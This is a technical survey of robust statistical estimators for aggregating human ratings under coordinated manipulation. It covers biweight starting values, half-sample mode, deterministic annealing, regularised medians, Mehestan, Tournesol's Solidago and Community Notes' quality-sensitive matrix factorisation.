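Knowing the honest scale reduces this weakness but does not remove it. The most harmful score moves closer to the honest ratings, to about 55. Four ratings of 55 still lower the biweight estimate to 65.6, compared with 66.0 for Huber's estimator and 67 for the median. A bloc that understands the method therefore has good reason to submit moderate scores. A human reviewer would also find a 55 harder to question, since it is only 7 points below the lowest honest rating.

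The maximum bias reflects this, because it covers every possible position of the bad ratings, but the breakdown point does not, and it is close to one half for the biweight with either scale. In his comment on *Breakdown and groups*, Hampel explains that he introduced the breakdown point to supplement the influence function, by indicating how far from the model the influence function's straight-line predictions could be useful. He had first defined a function for the bias at intermediate amounts of contamination, and then chose the breakdown point as the simplest summary.

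### Davies and Gather's criticism

In *Breakdown and groups*, Davies and Gather argued that the breakdown point depends on assumptions that statisticians often leave unstated. The upper limit of one half applies to estimators that shift along with the data. Without that restriction, sensible estimators can often reach a breakdown point at or near 1.

Their proof of the limit works by copying part of the data. In a small example, three values are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and the other three are the same values moved up by a large amount λ:

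1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ.

Either trio could be the original. Any estimator that shifts along with the data must break down on such a sample as λ grows.

Davies and Gather then changed 1.5 + λ to 1.51 + λ. The median still breaks down, but the proof no longer applies because the second trio is not an exact copy of the first. An estimator designed to look for the exact pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 could even find the right trio, so the median must have some further property that makes it fail here. They concluded that the breakdown point's success is more fragile than statisticians generally suppose, even for a simple centre.

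Rousseeuw replied that breakdown is a worst-case idea, so one sample on which every estimator fails is enough to establish the limit. He also supplied the missing property, which is that the median cannot move by more than 0.01 if no value does. Since the median fails on the first sample, it must also fail on the second. Hampel suspected that an estimator that could distinguish the two trios would be very fragile. He guessed that its breakdown point would be 0.005 under his original definition, which also counts small shifts in the data, such as rounding errors, as contamination.

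Tyler largely agreed with the criticism and extended it to redescending estimators. He argued that their breakdown point may be better treated as a description than a measure of quality, since a higher value does not necessarily mean a better estimator. He also questioned whether the breakdown point is the proportion of bad data a method can tolerate, because people disagree about what counts as bad data. In computer vision, a compact group of points may be the object the program is meant to find. Tyler credits the computer scientist Raymond Ng with comparing outliers to the *Sesame Street* song about one thing that is not like the others. If bad data are defined as values unlike any others, redescending estimators do not break down even at 99% contamination, while the median's breakdown point is still one half.

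Davies and Gather replied that they had not known this about redescending estimators and would otherwise have chosen another example. They suggested modifying the breakdown point so that the user first specifies the kind of contamination to protect against. If that contamination cannot reproduce the pattern of the good data somewhere else, an estimator can tolerate it in more than half of the data.

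Raters who click at random or misread the slider in different ways usually fit Ng's description, and a redescending estimator with a reliable scale estimate can withstand many of them. A coordinated bloc is the opposite case, because its members resemble each other more closely than the honest raters do. A single breakdown point therefore cannot describe an estimator's resistance to both scattered outliers and blocs.

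### When the scores cannot identify the honest group

No estimator can tell from the scores alone which of two groups is honest if the groups are the same size and their scores have the same spread. Suppose eight bloc members copy the spread of the eight honest ratings but score 30 points lower, giving 32, 36, 38, 40, 41, 43, 45 and 49. The sixteen scores could come from honest raters centred on 70.5 and a bloc trying to lower the result, or equally from honest raters centred on 40.5 and a bloc trying to raise it. Any method must return the same estimate in both cases, and because the two honest centres are 30 points apart, that estimate is at least 15 points off in one of them. Averaging all the scores gives 55.5, which is 15 points off in both.

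If the bloc grows to nine of seventeen raters, a method that picks the larger group's score returns the bloc's score. Picking the smaller group's score instead would fail on every panel where honest raters are the majority.

Detecting a bloc by the similarity of its scores requires an assumption about how honest people rate, and the bloc can evade detection with little loss of influence by varying its scores slightly. Eight honest people rarely all give the same score on a 100-point slider, so nine ratings of exactly 20 would look suspicious even though they are the majority. But if the near bloc gave 42, 44, 46 and 48 instead of four 45s, the height of its peak on its own would fall only from 4 to 3.90, using the biweight with the honest scale. On a five-point scale, the bloc would not need to vary its scores, because honest raters often give identical scores there too.

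Even a small group that clearly stands apart from the other raters may not be coordinated. If four people sincerely thought the answer deserved 45, the twelve ratings would be the same as with the near bloc, and the biweight with the honest scale would discard those four ratings completely. Distinguishing sincere disagreement from coordination requires information from outside the item, such as how the same people rated many other items.

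## 2005 to 2010: how the starting value decides the answer

A redescending estimator can give different answers for the same ratings depending on its starting value. With the far bloc included, the biweight reaches 70.5 if it starts from the median and 21.2 if it starts from 20, the bloc's score. Both runs use the panel's MAD of 10.38 as the scale and the usual constant of 4.685. A user who accepts a program's default start sees only one of these answers.

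### Local minima and their basins

With this scale, the biweight ignores any rating more than 48.6 points from the current estimate. When the estimate starts at 20, the four bloc ratings have full weight. Only three honest ratings count at all, the 62, the 66 and the 68, with weights of 0.06, 0.01 and less than 0.001. The other five have zero weight at every step. The first weighted average is 20.8, and the next two are 21.1 and 21.2, where the iteration stops.

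The total loss, rescaled so that a fully rejected rating counts as 1, has two low points with a peak between them.

| Centre | Total loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 21.2 | 7.98 | Local minimum |
| 31.3 | 8.09 | Peak |
| 70.5 | 4.25 | Lowest point |

A minimum's basin is the set of starting values that lead to it. Here every starting value below 31.3 leads to the minimum at 21.2, and every one above 31.3 leads to the minimum at 70.5.

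The iteration cannot cross the peak, because a step across it would have to pass through a higher loss than the one it started from. The parabola argument for Huber's loss rules this out for the biweight too, because the biweight's weights never increase with distance. The sum of parabolas only falls between the current estimate and the next one, and the total loss never lies above that sum, so the loss on that stretch is never higher than at the current estimate.

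An inaccurate starting value still works if it is on the right side of the peak. Even the mean, 53.7, leads to 70.5 here. However, the peak moves with the scale. With the honest scale of 5.19, the peak is at 42.3, which makes the bloc's basin 11 points wider.

With the near bloc and the honest scale, the loss has only one minimum, and even an estimate that starts at 45 eventually reaches 70.5. But the loss is almost flat around 49, where the estimate moves by less than 0.2 points per step. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.2 would report about 49.

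Cantoni and de Luna (2018), in *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data*, describe multiple minima as a drawback of redescending estimators and warn that the starting point needs care. They also note that the biweight's equation identifies the centre only locally, so the solution is unique only if the search stays in the right neighbourhood. Klooster and Nielsen prove that the biweight approaches the true centre, but their proof applies only to the estimate with the lowest total loss and does not cover a program that has stopped at another minimum.

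### Starting location and starting scale

An iterative estimator starts from a location and a scale, which affect the result in different ways. The next table uses the far bloc and keeps the scale fixed during each run.

| Scale | Biweight from 67 | Biweight from 20 | Huber from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.19 (honest ratings) | 70.5 | 20.0 | 66.0 |
| 10.38 (panel MAD) | 70.5 | 21.2 | 63.3 |
| 25.2 (standard deviation) | 55.2 | 55.2 | 53.7 |

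The starting location only selects among existing minima, so it has no effect on Huber's estimator, which has only one. The scale affects both estimators because it determines how many minima there are and where they lie. With the standard deviation as the scale, the biweight has a single minimum at 55.2, so no starting location can give a better answer.

A good starting location therefore doesn't guarantee a good scale. If the far bloc had seven members, the median would be 62, still within the range of the honest ratings. But the panel's MAD would be 25.2, and the biweight would move from 62 to 47.2, almost to the mean of 46.9.

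### Four ways to choose a start

The most common starting values are the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). As long as honest raters are the majority, the median cannot lie outside the range of their ratings, so a coordinated bloc with a distant score cannot pull the starting median to that score.

Another option is to compute Huber's estimate first and then take a few biweight steps. Huber's estimate doesn't depend on its starting value, so the final answer doesn't either. With the far bloc and the panel's MAD, the Huber estimate is 63.3, and the biweight steps from there give 69.1, 70.4 and 70.5. The Huber estimate is further off than the median, but the biweight steps lead to the same answer from either one.

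Victor Yohai's MM-estimators (1987) choose the starting location and the scale together:

1. Find the centre around which the ratings have the smallest M-scale, using a version with a 50% breakdown point.
2. Keep that scale, s, for the rest of the calculation.
3. Starting from that centre, run a redescending estimator with a larger tuning constant, which makes it more efficient on clean data.

For ratings from one symmetric, single-peaked distribution, *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) proves that the average loss in the third step is lowest at the true centre for any value of s. A panel with a bloc doesn't meet that condition. If the first step uses the biweight with a constant of 1.547, it finds the honest centre, 70.5, and a scale of 9.8 for both the far and the near bloc. The third step, which is meant to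 improve precision, stays at 70.5 with the far bloc but moves to 63.2 with the near bloc, because its larger constant brings the near bloc's ratings back into the range that gets weight.

The fourth option is to start from many places and keep the solution with the lowest total loss. This works on the far-bloc panel, where the loss is 4.25 at the honest solution and 7.98 at the bloc's. But the bloc's solution can have the lowest loss, especially when the rejection distance is short. With the honest scale and c = 1, the biweight started at the median still converges to 70.5, where the total loss is 9.12. The loss at 20 is only 8, so trying every start would return the bloc's score.

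David Bickel (not the Peter Bickel of the Princeton study) and Frühwirth ran into this problem in simulations for *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* (2005). They drew good values from a normal distribution and clustered the bad ones tightly 3.7 standard deviations above its centre. One method they tested takes the highest peak of a smoothed histogram, which amounts to finding the lowest total loss. With 30% bad values, this method had almost no bias in samples of 100. In samples of 500, its average error implies that it chose the cluster about half the time, and in samples of 1,000 it always did.

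More data made the method worse because its smoothing bumps get narrower as the sample grows. By the formula given earlier, a cluster containing 30% of the values has the higher peak once the bumps are narrower than 0.47 standard deviations of the honest values. Their width falls from about 0.66 with 100 values to 0.48 with 500 and 0.42 with 1,000. An earlier version of the program often stopped at a lower peak by mistake, and Bickel and Frühwirth report that this made it more robust.

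### The half-sample mode

Bickel and Frühwirth proposed a different starting location, the half-sample mode. It looks for the place where the ratings are most crowded and needs no scale:

1. Sort the ratings and find the shortest interval that contains half of them, rounding up.
2. Keep only those ratings and repeat.
3. When three are left, keep the two that are closest together, or return the middle one if the gaps are equal. When two are left, return their average.

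With the far bloc, the shortest interval containing six of the twelve ratings runs from 66 to 75. Within it, the shortest interval containing three ratings runs from 68 to 71 (70 to 73 is equally short and gives the same answer). The closest two of those three are 70 and 71, so the half-sample mode is 70.5. It is also 70.5 with the near bloc, because an interval containing the four 45s and two honest ratings is 21 points long, while the interval from 66 to 75 is only 9.

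If the bloc gives 60 instead, the interval from 60 to 66 contains all four bloc ratings and two honest ones. It is only 6 points long, so the method keeps it. The next step selects three identical scores, and the answer is 60. The answer changes abruptly as the bloc's rating rises from 56 to 57. At 56 it is still 70.5, but at 57 the two intervals are equally long, the published algorithm keeps the lower one, and the answer becomes 57. This is 13.5 points below the honest centre, while the mean of the same ratings is only 4.5 points below it and the median 3.5.

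The half-sample mode is also imprecise. With 20 clean normal values, its standard error in the simulations was 0.565 standard deviations, about twice the median's 0.271. With 1,000 values it was six times the median's. These weaknesses matter less for a starting value than for a final estimate. For example, if the bloc is at 60 and the biweight uses the panel's MAD, the loss has only one minimum, at 66.9, so even a start at 60 leads there.

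### Six starting schemes compared

Bickel and Frühwirth then tested six combinations of starting location and scale for Huber's estimator with k = 1.5. One scale, the shortest-half scale, is based on the length of the shortest interval that contains half the values. Another, the half-width scale, uses the peak of the smoothed histogram nearest the half-sample mode and is half that peak's width, measured halfway up. Both are scaled to match the standard deviation for normal data.

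The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for samples of 1,000, measured in standard deviations of the good values. The last row gives the error of the plain median in the same simulations.

| Starting location | Starting scale | 0% bad | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Standard deviation | 0.032 | 0.254 | 0.662 | 1.128 | 1.507 |
| Median | MAD | 0.033 | 0.175 | 0.426 | 0.884 | 1.510 |
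| Median | Shortest half | 0.032 | 0.209 | 0.524 | 1.064 | 1.504 |
| Half-sample mode | Shortest half | 0.032 | 0.209 | 0.524 | 1.064 | 1.504 |
| Median | Half-width | 0.032 | 0.198 | 0.450 | 0.807 | 1.420 |
| Half-sample mode | Half-width | 0.032 | 0.198 | 0.451 | 0.809 | 1.311 |
| Plain median | None | 0.040 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.568 | 0.969 |

Bickel and Frühwirth concluded that the median and MAD are the better starting values at low contamination, and that the half-sample mode and half-width are better at high contamination. The median and MAD did best at 10% and 20% contamination for every sample size. At 40%, the half-sample mode and half-width did best in samples of 100 or more, and tied with the median and half-width in samples of 20.

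Most of these differences come from the scale. The two schemes that use the shortest half have identical errors at every sample size and contamination level, as expected with a convex loss. The two half-width schemes differ noticeably only at 40% contamination. A convex loss with a single minimum cannot produce that gap if both schemes use the same fixed scale, so either the scales differed slightly or the iteration stopped before converging.

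At 40% contamination, even the best of the six schemes does poorly, with an error of 1.311, not far below the plain mean's bias of 1.49. The plain median has a smaller error than all six schemes at every contaminated level in the table, so for a bloc of this kind, using the median without the Huber step reduces error more than choosing a better starting value.

The half-sample mode is unreliable at 40% contamination. Its average error implies that it landed in the cluster in about three samples out of ten. In large samples, the shortest interval that contains half the values, all of them good, is about 2.77 standard deviations long. The shortest interval that contains half the values and includes the whole cluster is almost the same length, so which of the two is shorter in a given sample depends on chance.

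### Deterministic annealing

Another approach is to begin with a loss that has only one minimum and change it gradually into a redescending one. Frühwirth and Waltenberger (2010), in *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing*, do this with the weight

w(u) = exp(−u²/2τ) / (exp(−u²/2τ) + exp(−c²/2τ)),

where u is a rating's distance from the estimate in units of scale, c is the cutoff and τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, the weight has a simple interpretation. Suppose that good ratings are normal, that good and bad ratings are equally likely beforehand, and that the density of bad ratings is constant and equal to the height of the normal curve at c. The weight is then the probability that the rating is good.

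At very high temperatures every weight is close to one half, so the estimate is the mean. As the temperature approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for ratings within the cutoff c and 0 for those beyond it, so the estimate becomes the average of the ratings within the cutoff. For c = 2.5, this average is 90% efficient on clean normal data. The algorithm starts at a high temperature, finds the minimum, lowers the temperature slightly and searches again from that minimum.

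An earlier version by Li (1996) used exp(−u²/2τ) alone as one of its weights. With that weight, the effective cutoff shrinks as the temperature τ falls, so fewer ratings count. On clean normal data at τ = 0.1, the resulting estimate has about 14 times the variance of the mean. Frühwirth and Waltenberger avoid this by keeping the cutoff fixed.

They illustrated the method with 500 simulated values, 364 good and 136 bad. Both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres were 6 units apart. The cutoff was 2.5. For the scale they used the median distance from the half-sample mode, which was 1.31, while the MAD was 1.56. At high temperatures the loss was nearly a parabola. As the temperature fell, two minima appeared, and the algorithm ended in the deeper one, at the good values.

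Frühwirth and Waltenberger then moved the groups closer together. At a separation of 5 units, the second minimum had disappeared but the estimate was still unbiased. At 4 units it had a small bias, and at 3 units a clear one. They note that the median was unaffected by the separation, but with 27% of the values on one side, it is about half a unit off at every separation they tried.

The method also did well on simulated particle collisions, where the task is to find the point from which the tracks of new particles spread out. Starting from the least-squares fit, the estimator without annealing came within 100 micrometres of the true point in 1,422 cases at τ = 1 and in 1,004 at τ = 0.01. Annealing raised these counts to 1,913 and 1,939. The least-squares fit is the equivalent of the mean, which is a poor starting value, so the test did not compare annealing with a start from something like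 the median.

### Does annealing remove the dependence on the start?

Frühwirth and Waltenberger describe the final estimate as totally independent of the starting value, and every start does lead to the same answer. This is because the loss at high temperature has a single minimum near the mean, and every run passes through that point as the temperature falls. Annealing therefore always starts, in effect, from the mean, which a bloc of coordinated raters can move.

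They add that the algorithm is almost certain to find the deeper minimum if the high-temperature minimum is closer to that minimum than to the other one. If the two groups are well separated, the mean is always closer to the larger group, so a minority of bad values cannot violate this condition. The condition can fail when a bloc's ratings are close enough to mix with some of the honest ones.

Suppose six bloc members give 50, the scale is the honest raters' 5.19, the cutoff is 2.5 and the final temperature is 1. The loss then has two minima, one at 55.2 and a slightly deeper one at 70.3. Annealing ends at 55.2, which is closer to the mean of 61.7. The same estimator started at τ = 1 from the median, 64, reaches 70.3, so in this case annealing does worse than the simplest starting value.

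The near bloc of four causes a different failure. Frühwirth and Waltenberger's own scale estimate gives 9.64 for this panel, so the cutoff is 24.1 points. At τ = 0.01, when the weights are nearly all or nothing, there are again two minima. One is at 62.0, where all twelve ratings are within the cutoff and the estimate is the mean, and the other is at 70.5, where the bloc is 25.5 points away and has no weight.

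| Start | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Annealing from a high temperature | 62.0 |
| Median, 67 | 62.0 |
| Half-sample mode, 70.5 | 70.5 |

The minimum at 62.0 has the lower loss, so a search for the lowest loss would also choose it. Of the three starting values, only the half-sample mode leads to the centre of the honest ratings, and it would have been the worst start if the bloc had been at 57.

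### Reporting every solution

Since no start is best for every bloc, a study can report all the solutions instead of letting the program choose one unseen. On a slider from 0 to 100 this takes very little computing:

1. Choose the scale and the tuning constant before looking at the scores, if possible with a scale borrowed from other items.
2. Run the estimator from every whole number between 0 and 100, with a strict stopping rule, and merge the runs that end in the same place.
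3. For each solution, record its total loss, the starts that lead to it and the number of ratings that keep at least half their weight.
4. Repeat with the scale halved and doubled.
5. Use a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the solution reached from the median, for the score itself, and send an item to a reviewer if another solution has the support of two or more raters or if the answer changes much with the scale.

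For the far bloc and the panel's MAD, the second and third steps give the following.

| Solution | Total loss | Starts that lead to it | Ratings with at least half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.5 | 4.25 | 32 to 100 | 8 |
| 21.2 | 7.98 | 0 to 31 | 4 |

This shows a reviewer that four people gave a very different score from the other eight, which the number 70.5 does not show. The count of ratings is needed because one careless rater far from everyone else also creates a minimum.

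With the near bloc, the panel's MAD gives only one solution, 63.0, so the list of solutions does not reveal a problem. The fourth step does, because halving the scale changes the answer to 70.5. The procedure cannot determine which answer is right, and a bloc closer to the honest ratings may pass both checks.

Newer estimators have the same difficulty. Labouriau (2026), in *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference with an Application to Robust Estimation*, multiplies each observation by a fixed bell-shaped weight, averages the results and looks for the parameter value that would produce the same average. The weight is centred on a fixed point and not on the current estimate, but the equation can still have several solutions. In one of Labouriau's examples, half of all observations fall exactly on an unknown point θ and the other half follow a standard normal distribution. The expected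 weighted average is

½ θ exp(−θ²/2σ²),

where σ is the width of the weight. This rises until θ reaches σ and then falls, so with σ = 3, a point at 2 and a point at about 4.1 give the same average.

Labouriau recommends starting the search at a robust estimate such as the median, choosing a weight wide enough to cover every plausible value, or matching several averages at once. A wider weight also lets in more of the bad observations. Labouriau acknowledges that contamination at intermediate distances can still affect the estimate, and leaves the breakdown point and the maximum bias for later work.

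## 2022 to 2026: rating platforms that expect manipulation

An estimator with a breakdown point of one half is safe only while honest raters are the majority. Researchers who assign raters to items can usually ensure this, but on an open platform people choose what to rate, and most items get only a few ratings. Some items may have no honest ratings, so a single dishonest user can set the median.

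*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) limited each voter's effect on the scores, without assuming anything about the share of bad raters. Its condition, L-Lipschitz resilience, is that removing any one voter's ratings changes each item's score by at most a chosen amount L. Ten dishonest voters can then move an item's score by at most 10L, whether they are a tenth of the item's raters or all of them.

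The median does not meet this condition, even on items with many ratings. If 1,000 people give an item 0 and 1,000 give it 10, one more rating decides whether the median is 0 or 10.

### The quadratically regularised median

Allouah and colleagues' replacement for the median is the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − xᵢ|.

The sum is the ordinary median's loss. The first term is a penalty for moving away from a default score, here 0. The proof that one contributor can move the result by at most L takes four steps:

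1. Let q be the score without the contributor and q′ the score with them. Let f be the total loss without them.
2. The slope of f is zero at q. The penalty's slope is z/L, which rises by 1/L per unit, and the slope of the other terms never falls. At q′, the slope of f is therefore at least |q′ − q|/L in size.
3. Since q′ minimises the full loss, the contributor's own term must cancel that slope. Their term is a plain distance, so its slope is never larger than 1 in size.
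4. So |q′ − q|/L is at most 1, and |q′ − q| is at most L.

The argument also holds at the ratings, where the loss has corners and "slope" can mean any value between the slopes on the two sides.

Suppose L = 1 and one rater gives an item 10. Below 10, the slope of the loss is z − 1, which is zero at z = 1, so the score is 1. With four raters at 10, the slope is z − 4 and the score is 4. With ten, the score reaches 10, and more raters at 10 don't change it. In general, unless the score equals one of the ratings, its distance from the default is L times the difference between the number of ratings above it and the number below it.

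The same limit applies to attackers and honest enthusiasts, so items with few ratings stay near the default even if every rater is sincere. The scores for the example panel, with a default of 50, are as follows.

| L | Eight honest ratings | With either bloc of four | Most that four people can ever move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| 5 | 68 | 62 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 | 66 | 80 |

With L = 1 the bloc has little effect, but the honest raters alone bring the score only to 58, 12.5 points below their centre. With L = 20 the result is close to the ordinary median and about as biased. That bias also returns as the panel grows. With ten times as many raters in the same proportions, L = 1 gives 70 without the bloc and 66 with it. Each rater can still move the score by at most one point, but the bloc now has forty raters and can move it by up to 40.

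### Mehestan: putting contributors on one scale

A regularised median only makes sense if the scores are on a common scale. Standardising each contributor's scores separately does not achieve this when people rate different items, and Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods of this kind can fail to recover even preferences that every voter shares. Their algorithm, Mehestan, instead compares voters through the items they have in common:

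1. Rescale each voter's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. For every two voters, find the pairs of items that both scored and that each of them scored differently. The ratio between the two voters' gaps shows how much to stretch one voter's scores to match the other's. Combine these ratios into one scaling factor per voter.
3. Combine the remaining differences on shared items into one shift per voter.
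4. Take the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each item.

One of their examples has four items with true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters rate only the first three items, as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half rate the last three, as 0, 4 and 6. The first step turns the first group's scores into 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's into 0, 2/3 and 1. Both groups now have a gap of 2/3 between the two shared items, so no stretching is needed. But the first group's scores for those items are 1/3 higher, so the third step lowers all of that group's scores by 1/6 and raises the second group's by 1/6. With enough voters, the final scores are −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, whose gaps have the correct ratio of 1:2:1. Averaging right after the first step would have given a ratio of 1:4:1.

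Dishonest voters could also manipulate the scaling factors and shifts, so Mehestan computes them with a clipped mean. It sets a window around the regularised median, moves any value outside the window to the nearest edge, and then averages. The window widens as more voters take part, and once it covers all the values, the result is the plain mean. Each voter's effect stays bounded because their share of the average shrinks as the window grows.

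Mehestan is certain to recover unanimous preferences if every item has at least

(8/L) × (largest gap between true values / smallest gap)²

ratings, and if every two voters share a pair of items that each scored differently. In the example with four items, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so L = 0.1 requires 1,280 ratings per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but halving L doubles the guaranteed number. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off. They also conjecture that no algorithm with this kind of resilience can always recover preferences that only a majority shares.

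The experiment on Mehestan used simulated votes by 150 people on 300 items. Every honest voter had the same preferences but a different scale. Half of them never rated the best fifth of the items, and the other half never rated the worst fifth. When voters rated enough items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well, while rescaling each voter's ratings separately and taking the median did not. When voters rated very few items, Mehestan did worse than that simpler method because too few voters had items in common.

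In a second test, the dishonest voters formed a bloc whose members rated every item and all gave it the same random score, while each honest voter rated about 8% of the items. If a tenth of the voters were dishonest, an average item would have 15 dishonest ratings and about 11 honest ones. Mehestan with L = 0.1 was less affected by the bloc than a version with no limit, which did poorly because the bloc could distort everyone's scaling. Without dishonest voters, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

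### Tournesol and Solidago

Tournesol, the volunteer platform for rating YouTube videos, has used an adapted version of Mehestan since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider to show which they would recommend more widely. A generalised Bradley–Terry model turns each person's comparisons into scores, and Solidago then matches everyone's scale to those of up to 100 of the most active trusted contributors.

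Some of the resulting scores were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so Solidago also needs a measure of spread that no individual can distort. Its regularised deviation is

D + regularised quantile of (|xᵢ − m| − D),

where m is the regularised median and D is a default deviation. The regularised quantile works like the regularised median but can target any percentile. One contributor can change the deviation by at most 2L, because they can move m by L and the quantile by another L.

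With L = 1, D = 1 and the 50th percentile, a single rating of 10 gives a regularised median m of 1, which is 9 away from the rating. Subtracting D leaves 8, the second regularisation reduces this to 1, and adding D back gives a deviation of 2. With four raters at 10, the deviation is 5 because m is only 4, even though the raters agree perfectly. With ten raters at 10, m reaches 10 and the deviation falls to 0. Hoang and colleagues therefore interpret the deviation as disagreement with the regularised median, not as ordinary spread.

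Solidago rescales scores by applying this idea to all contributors' scores together, using the 90th percentile of the distances. It weights each score in inverse proportion to the number of videos its contributor has compared, so someone who compares a thousand videos has no more influence on the scale than someone who compares ten.

A regularised quantile with L = 0.1 then combines the scores for each video, and the formula 100x/√(1 + x²) converts the result x to a displayed score between −100 and 100. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20. Even if every contributor gives a video the highest possible score, its displayed score cannot exceed these values.

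| Contributors with full voting rights | Highest possible displayed score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 44.7 |
| 10 | 70.7 |

A recommendation therefore requires at least three contributors. Hoang and colleagues chose L = 0.1 after looking at the distribution of scores on the platform. They feared that with L = 0.05 only videos with very many contributors would get a noteworthy score. With L = 0.2, three contributors were enough for a score above 40.

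Tournesol sets the default score, which affects videos with few ratings, at the 15th percentile of rated videos. People mostly compare videos they think are good, so using the average would overrate unrated videos. Tournesol also aims for the 20th percentile of contributors' scores instead of the median, which favours videos that nearly everyone likes over those that half the contributors love and half dislike. The formula as printed gives scores above the estimate four times the weight of those below it, which would produce the 80th percentile, so it is worth checking the direction before implementing it.

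Limiting each account's influence does not stop one person from gaining more influence by opening a hundred accounts. Tournesol gives full trust to people with an email address from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, and they can vouch for others. A user can add at most four times their own trust in total, no matter how many fake accounts they vouch for or how many those accounts vouch for in turn. Accounts without any trust still count a little, but on a video that no trusted user has compared, they share at most two full votes. This keeps the displayed score at or below 19.6, just under the threshold.

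Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on 30 simulated users and 50 items. The untrustworthy users wanted the opposite of what the others wanted. With a small L, the results correlated positively with the true scores, apparently even when most users were untrustworthy. A larger L gave more accurate results when most users were trustworthy. The simulation assumed that every user with a trusted email address was honest, which helps the system considerably.

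By the time of the paper, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. The average video had therefore appeared in only about 11 comparisons, some of them by the same person. Hoang and colleagues prove limits on a contributor's influence in individual steps but not in the whole process, where they can affect a score through trust, scaling and aggregation at once.

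### Community Notes: agreement between opposing groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), relies on who agrees with whom. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes the ratings and the algorithm. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the basic model, in which the rating of note j by rater i is

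μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢδⱼ + error.

Here μ is the average rating and αᵢ measures how generous the rater is. The rater's position γᵢ and the note's position δⱼ lie on an axis that usually corresponds to political ideology. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, βⱼ, is the note's quality. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone by least squares, with small penalties on large values. This is a matrix factorisation because it approximates the table of ratings with a few numbers per rater and per note.

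Suppose ten people rate a note, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Eight are on one side of the axis (γ = 1) and rate it 1, and two are on the other side (γ = −1) and rate it 0. The mean is 0.8. If we ignore the penalties and differences in generosity, the model fits these ratings exactly with δ = 0.5 and μ + β = 0.5. The model predicts that a neutral person would give the note a rating of μ + β, which stays at 0.5 even if twenty more people from the first side rate the note 1. It would be 1 if the two people on the other side also rated the note 1.

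This stops a one-sided bloc from deciding the outcome by numbers alone, but the system has no information about the politics of new accounts. The penalties keep their estimated positions close to zero, so the model treats them as neutral, and ratings from neutral people count most towards quality. If five new accounts rate the note 1, the predicted rating from a neutral person rises from 0.5 to 0.72.

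### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

Once the model has removed generosity and ideology from the ratings, it estimates a note's quality as almost a plain average of what is left. Someone who rates at random counts as much as someone who reads every note carefully. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, the quality sensitivity ρᵢ, and replace βⱼ with ρᵢβⱼ. If dᵢⱼ is a rating after removing generosity and ideology, the two main estimates are

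quality of note j = Σρᵢdᵢⱼ / (Σρᵢ² + λ), summed over its raters, and

ρᵢ = (Σdᵢⱼβⱼ + λ) / (Σβⱼ² + λ), summed over the rater's notes, or 0 if this is negative.

The second formula measures how strongly a person's ratings rise and fall with the estimated quality of the notes. The constant λ keeps ρ close to 1 for people who have rated few notes. The program alternates between the two estimates, so it needs no outside judgement of which notes are good.

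A more familiar statistical approach would give most weight to the raters whose ratings the model predicts best. Goyal and colleagues found that this favors the wrong raters, because a strict partisan is easy to predict from ideology, and someone who rates every note helpful is also easy to predict. On real data, this approach gave much more weight to raters with more extreme positions.

They fitted their model to 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes by 412,381 people from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters kept close to their original influence, but the lowest 1% had less than 0.48 times that influence and the highest 1% had more than 1.45 times. To check whether sensitivity is a lasting trait, they split each person's ratings into random halves and estimated it separately in each. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.89 for people with at least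 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, so a rater's sensitivity is hard to estimate from a short history.

Nobody knows the true quality of these notes, so Goyal and colleagues set four criteria for judging a method:

- Estimates should settle quickly as ratings arrive.
- Attacks should not move the targeted notes far.
- The method should identify which raters are informative.
- The estimates should approach true quality as ratings accumulate.

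A method that gave every note the same score would meet the first two perfectly, so they are not enough without the last.

To test speed, they estimated each new note's quality from random samples of its ratings and compared the results with the estimate from a model fitted after most of the ratings were in. They used only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings. The errors are mean squared errors on standardised scores.

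| Ratings used per note | Error, basic model | Error, new model | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.468 | 0.328 | 27% |
| 40 | 0.249 | 0.169 | 26% |
| 80 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 30% |
| 160 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 40% |

Goyal and colleagues point out that this test compares each model with its own later estimates, so a model that quickly settled on wrong answers would also do well. They therefore simulated ratings with known quality. When 30% of the simulated raters ignored quality, the squared error was 0.194 with the basic model and 0.143 with the new one. With no such raters, the errors were closer, at 0.107 and 0.101. The simulated ratings followed the new model's assumptions, which favours it.

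### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

In the first simulated attack on the real data, Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 people. A third of these attackers voted purely by ideology, a third voted at random and a third rated everything helpful. A randomly chosen honest rater had a higher ρ than a randomly chosen attacker about 96% of the time, even when attackers were 58% of active raters. But the attackers still kept about half of an honest rater's influence.

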